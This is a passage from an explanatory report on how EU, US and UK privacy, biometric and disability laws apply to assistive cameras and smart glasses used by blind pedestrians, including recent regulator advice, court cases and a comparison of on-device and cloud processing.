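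A blind pedestrian's obstacle detector is more like the translation example than like Mr Ryneš's camera under the eaves. He kept recordings to use against the people in them, whereas the phone keeps none and isn't used to identify anyone. But a pavement is not obviously a private context. Luxembourg's data protection authority expects the GDPR to apply to filming passers-by in public, and warns that people who record on public roads could have serious difficulty showing a valid legal basis. According to PPC Land, Hamburg's regulator also holds wearers of Meta's glasses, as well as Meta, responsible for getting bystanders' permission.

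Both regulators were discussing recordings, so the user in the running example has a good claim to the exemption, though a court would still have to test it. The claim weakens if the user saves clips of strangers, and it probably fails at work. A blind physiotherapist who wears the phone may be exempt while walking to the clinic but be a controller, or an employee of one, in the treatment room.

The exemption never extends to companies. Even when the user is exempt, the GDPR applies to a controller that supplies the means of processing.

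### The legal basis

Any controller outside the exemption needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases. Consent is the best known, but it works badly for recording in public. The EDPB thinks a maker would struggle to get valid consent from people it has no relationship with. According to SmarterArticles, the EDPB also rules out asking for consent after the recording, so a user who explains the camera afterwards hasn't obtained valid consent.

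The usual alternative is legitimate interest, which involves a three-step test (Euronews, 2024). The controller has to identify its interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people affected. Safe walking is clearly a legitimate interest, and in Ryneš the Court accepted that protecting a family's health and life could count as one.

To satisfy the second step, the controller must collect and keep only what the stated purpose needs, which is called data minimisation. The running example's 7,200 small frames are easier to defend than the 108,000 full-size ones that the same phone could record in an hour. European regulators have also advised deleting raw sensor data as soon as software has extracted what it needs, and CNIL reports that several countries prohibit collecting data "just in case". The example's five-second limit follows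 this advice. Nobody sees the pictures before they are deleted, which helps with the third step, so the example would probably pass overall.

Legitimate interest probably would not justify training an AI model on the frames a device records. According to SmarterArticles, the EDPB doesn't rule it out, but thinks the balance would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" while bystanders are so poorly informed. People who don't know about the camera can hardly expect their images to be used for training. The controller must also show that training is compatible with its original purpose for collecting the frames.

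A developer could fairly argue that training a better kerb detector helps blind people, unlike training an advertising system, and that this should count in the balance. It would still have to explain why it needs customers' footage of strangers when it could film with recruits and blur faces before labelling.

An earlier opinion by the EDPB (2024) describes how a company can show that a trained model is anonymous, for example by limiting the personal data it collects and testing whether attackers can extract any from the model. According to Euronews, the likelihood of identifying someone must be "insignificant". A model that scores left, right and straight on is much more likely to meet that standard than one that writes descriptions. Either way, the company needs a legal basis for the training.

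### What notice the controller owes

A recent Court of Justice ruling, C-422/24, makes it hard for controllers who use worn cameras to avoid giving notice. Ticket inspectors on Stockholm's public transport wore body cameras, and the Swedish regulator fined the operator, partly because it had told passengers too little. The dispute was over which of two GDPR articles applied. Article 13 covers data that a controller collects from the person concerned, and requires notice at the time of collection. Article 14 covers data from other sources. It usually allows up to a month to give notice, and makes an exception where doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

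In December 2025 the Court held that Article 13 applies because a camera pointed at passengers collects data from them, even if they do nothing to provide it. The controller can give the notice in layers, such as a sign with the essentials and fuller details somewhere easy to find.

An exempt user owes passers-by no notice under the GDPR, but a company that receives frames from thousands of phones must inform them and can't argue that doing so would be too much work. A chest-worn camera keeps passing new people, so the company can't rely on a sign by the door as a tram operator can. Displaying the word "CAMERA" in capitals across the phone doesn't identify the company. Luxembourg's data protection authority considers an indicator light insufficient on its own, and the EDPB doubts that ordinary privacy notices can inform strangers. A maker that can't find a way to inform passers-by has a strong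 legal reason to keep the frames on the phone.

### Biometric and health data

The GDPR prohibits processing certain kinds of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A photograph of a face counts as this kind of biometric data only when software converts the face into a template for recognising that person, which the running example doesn't do.

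The button for recognising consenting friends is harder to classify, because it may also analyse a stranger's face. If the phone does the analysis, the user can again claim the household exemption. If the provider's server did it, the provider would be responsible for biometric data from people who never agreed, even if it discarded every failed match.

The rules on health data mainly concern the user's own data. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the Court of Justice ruled that customers' orders were health data even when the medicines needed no prescription, because others could infer something about the buyer's health from an order. An account with a navigation service for blind people supports a firmer inference, so the service's maker should ask for explicit consent to hold account data and should not share its customer list with advertisers.

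Under the EDPB's older guidelines on video cameras, footage of a bystander in a wheelchair is not health data merely because the wheelchair is visible, but it becomes health data if somebody uses it to infer an illness. A stored sentence about a man leaving a pharmacy might or might not be health data under this test, which is another reason for a server to delete its answers.

### Indicators, sensitive places and disability aids in the October statement

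According to SmarterArticles, the EDPB wants more than a small light and suggests indicators visible in many lighting conditions, shutter sounds, spoken commands, phone alerts for people who opt in, and frames that look different from ordinary glasses. Indicators should be "impossible or difficult to disable", and a device should not be able to record while something covers its indicator. The EDPB acknowledges in a footnote that people with visual impairments may not see an LED. It also warns that people may mistake a white LED for a reflection.

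The board names medical facilities, schools, changing rooms, swimming pools and toilets as places where recording may be inappropriate or illegal. It also worries that people who feel watched will behave less freely, even if they know what the glasses are. B.T.'s *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026) reports that the board wants common industry standards and public information campaigns.

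In its statement, the EDPB lists disability aids as one of several uses, with audio assistance and real-time hazard warnings as examples. This recognises their benefit but doesn't exempt them. Soares reports that European Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen likewise said in early December that possible benefits for disabled people don't exempt the glasses from EU law.

Some of the proposed indicators could cause problems on an assistive device. For example, if the camera must stop whenever something covers the light, a slipped scarf could cut off the user's obstacle warnings. The board's wording concerns recording, so a designer can follow it by blocking only storage and transmission.

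### The Dutch advice, the Amsterdam case and the EU reform

On November 19 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use. *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (Leudal.nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that the AP examined six models and tested two extensively in staged situations. During a simulated resuscitation, one pair repeatedly produced the message that an ambulance was on its way, though nobody had called one. The glasses also made mistakes with medicine leaflets.

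On nearly all the models of glasses, the recording light was hard to see and easy to tape over, and most kept filming with the tape in place. Several had security flaws that could let someone nearby connect to the glasses, view recordings or operate the camera. The AI features sent data to external servers, mostly outside the EU, so GDPR rules on international transfers also apply.

The AP accepts that the glasses can be valuable to people with low vision or low literacy, and stresses that these users in particular need reliable technology. The wording "for general use" therefore does not rule out a blind person buying them. But the AP tested only two pairs, and such products change quickly, so a blind buyer would do better to repeat the medicine-leaflet test on the current model than to rely on the AP's result.

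A court could go further than the AP. On November 26 the consumers' association Consumentenbond and two foundations, Offlimits and The Firewall, asked an Amsterdam court to ban sales of Meta's camera glasses in the Netherlands (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming*). Meta replied that it did not design the glasses for secret filming, that it can't be responsible for misuse, and that politicians or the regulator should decide on a ban. The AP has said that an outright ban is not the solution, and the Dutch cabinet saw no reason for one in September.

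According to Soares, the claimants also want changes to glasses already in use and an order that stops Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. That order would harm disabled wearers much less than a sales ban would. The two sides also disagree about what the glasses can do. Meta told the court that people can't use them for face recognition, but according to The Firewall's *Meta-bril herkent gezichten, ondanks wat Meta de rechter vertelt*, they can, and fairly easily.

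The Firewall's *Stop de Meta AI bril* gave December 10 as the expected date of the ruling, but Soares, writing after the hearing, expects it by December 24. These are summary proceedings, which produce quick provisional orders, so the ruling may not be final. In Germany, the federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban on November 24, arguing that buyers were not told that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law.

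EU governments want to change the GDPR in the opposite direction. In October the Council, which represents them, agreed a position that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training. The Commission had proposed pairing this with an unconditional right to object. Soares reports that the Council removed that right and referred instead to the GDPR's existing Article 21, under which a person objects on grounds relating to their own situation and the company must stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue.

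Kleanthi Sardeli of noyb argues that the Council's version would let companies carry on training. Article 21 requires the company to show compelling reasons, which weakens that criticism somewhat. Neither version helps a bystander who never noticed the camera. The Council's position isn't law until the European Parliament agrees to a text, so a developer should not design a product around it yet.

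### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. People may usually photograph what they can see from a public place, and several federal appeals courts have recognised a constitutional right to film the police in public. The running example would therefore raise few objections under federal law.

State criminal law prohibits some filming in public. In Boston, witnesses accused a man of using camera sunglasses and a phone to record children at a spray pool, where some families were changing their children behind towels. He was arraigned in September on 69 further charges of photographing the intimate parts of children and pleaded not guilty, according to SmarterArticles. Whether such laws apply depends on what someone films and how, so they don't put an ordinary navigation app at legal risk.

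Recording sound carries more legal risk than recording images, and a navigation app that records no sound avoids that risk. Federal wiretap law generally allows a person to record a conversation they are part of, but about a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent for at least some conversations. California's law protects confidential communications and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. A microphone that runs for a whole walk also picks up conversations between strangers, which the federal rule doesn't allow the user to record. Whether recording them is legal then depends partly on whether the speakers could reasonably expect privacy, which is more likely for a quiet talk on a bench than for a shout across the street.

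The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the strictest well-known law on face scans. It requires a private entity, including an individual, to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. A person can sue without proving harm, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if intentional or reckless. If an app made face templates of 200 people during one walk in Chicago, the claims could reach $200,000 at the lower rate.

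Two rulings narrow that risk. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeal court rejected a claim about fingerprint and face data that stayed on users' devices, because Apple did not possess or collect the data. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who didn't use Facebook sued over photographs that friends had uploaded. A federal appeals court accepted that the law protects non-users, but he lost because the face data could not identify him. An obstacle detector that processes no faces carries less legal risk than a device that relies on either ruling. *Barnett* gives some support to recognising friends on the device, but Apple's customers had chosen to switch the feature on, and passers-by have not.

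Most action on camera glasses so far has come through lawsuits, a letter from two senators to Meta, and local rules. Philadelphia's courts have banned all smart glasses, and CNIL cites a report that violators could face arrest.

### When a venue must admit an assistive camera

A ban on cameras can be disability discrimination if it shuts out people who need a camera because of a disability. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies when a disabled customer needs them, unless a change would fundamentally alter what the business offers. State and local governments have a similar duty.

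Federal rules require venues to admit canes, wheelchairs and service animals. They don't mention navigation cameras, so the owner of one has to rely on the general duty to make reasonable modifications. The Supreme Court applied that duty in *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), when a golfer with a circulatory disorder wanted to use a cart in tournaments that required walking. The Court ruled for him because walking was not essential to the competition. By the same reasoning, a museum that bans cameras to protect copyright would struggle to show that allowing a phone that stores no pictures would fundamentally alter what it offers. A venue that bans cameras in changing rooms to protect undressed people has a much stronger argument.

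A venue can't always justify refusing a device by citing security. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld orders allowing Stephanie Enyart, a legally blind law graduate, to take bar examinations on a computer with her usual screen-reading and magnifying software. The examiners had offered other aids and worried about the security of their questions. The court applied an ADA rule for examinations that is stricter than the one for shops and theatres, so a theatre may have more freedom to offer another effective aid, such as an usher who guides the customer to a seat.

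Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to take reasonable steps to avoid putting disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. The duty is anticipatory, so a venue should plan for blind customers before one is standing at the door. The policies that British venues adopted in August would fare differently:

| Policy | Effect on the running example | Likely adjustment |
|---|---|---|
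| Wetherspoons bars recording without consent | None, if the phone stores and sends nothing | Train staff to recognise the difference |
| ATG Theatres asks people to take camera glasses off | Could remove a similar aid between the door and the seat | Allow guidance until the performance starts |
| Courts in England and Wales confiscate camera glasses | Could leave a blind witness without guidance in the building | Arrange it with the court in advance, or provide a guide |

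Courts are the hardest case because a 1925 statute makes it an offence to take photographs in them. A blind visitor whose device overwrites each frame after five seconds may still commit that offence. The British minister Satvir Kaur told parliament that the government is considering limits on smart glasses "in certain settings" and on sales to certain users, according to a photo caption published by The Firewall.

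EU law protects disabled people less uniformly. A directive from 2000 requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation, so a blind employee can ask to use the phone at work. The European Accessibility Act makes phones, online shops and banking services more accessible, but it doesn't oblige a theatre to admit a particular device. National laws provide some of the missing protection. Dutch equal-treatment law, for instance, requires service providers to make effective adjustments for disabled people unless these impose a disproportionate burden.

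That duty can conflict with the AP's advice. The authority recommends that hospitals, courts and religious buildings ban camera glasses in their house rules, according to Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026). A hospital that follows the advice should make an exception for assistive devices that neither save nor send pictures.

Staff need a simple way to apply such an exception. American law lets them ask two questions about a service dog: whether the person needs it because of a disability, and what it has been trained to do. They may not demand documentation. A venue could treat cameras similarly by asking whether the person uses the device because of a disability and whether it saves or sends pictures. Some people will lie, but anyone determined to film secretly can already hide a camera, and the venue can still remove anyone it catches recording.

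### Assessing two versions of the same walk

The GDPR requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, such as large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places. The controller describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, sets out the risks to people and says how it will reduce them.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of the running example. One keeps all analysis on the phone and stores nothing. The other sends all 7,200 frames to a server, keeps them for 30 days and uses them for training. Suppose also that the device has 10,000 users, who each walk for an hour a day and pass 200 people. The server then receives 72 million frames a day from 2 million encounters, and after a month it holds more than 2 billion frames.

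| Question | On the phone, nothing stored | Cloud, with training |
|---|---|---|
| Is it personal data? | Yes, for about five seconds | Yes, for 30 days, and possibly inside the model afterwards |
| Who is the controller? | Probably the user, for the frames | The maker, and the AI provider if it has a say in their use |
| Does the household exemption apply? | Probably | Not to either company |
| What is the legal basis? | Legitimate interest, if the exemption fails | Legitimate interest for guidance; doubtful for training |
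| What notice do bystanders get? | None required if the exemption holds | Required at the time of capture, and very hard to give |
| Is there biometric or health data? | The user's account reveals a disability | The same, plus anything the company infers about bystanders |
| Do frames leave the EU? | No | Possibly, which requires transfer safeguards |
| Does Illinois law apply to faces? | Not if the app makes no face templates | Yes, if the server makes templates that can identify people |
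| Can a venue refuse it? | Harder to justify | Easier, because the venue can object to transmission |

In both versions, the frames are personal data and the user's account needs the same protection, but almost everything else differs. The cloud version makes at least one company a data controller with duties to millions of strangers it can't contact, and its use of data for training has the weakest legal basis of anything in the table.

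The developer could fix many of these problems and still process images in the cloud. It could stop using the data for training, which is the purpose that is hardest to justify. It could also upload only cropped frames that the user asks about and delete them after answering, which would leave out most bystanders and end the 30-day archive. The company would still be a controller and have to notify anyone recognisable in the few frames it received.

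A regulator should be able to see from the assessment who made each choice and what evidence they had. For the on-device version, that evidence could include the flight-mode test, a record of the app's network traffic and a search of the phone's storage after a walk. The developer should repeat all three checks after every update that affects the camera, because one new feature, such as cloud descriptions that switch on by default, can move the product from the left-hand column to the right-hand one.
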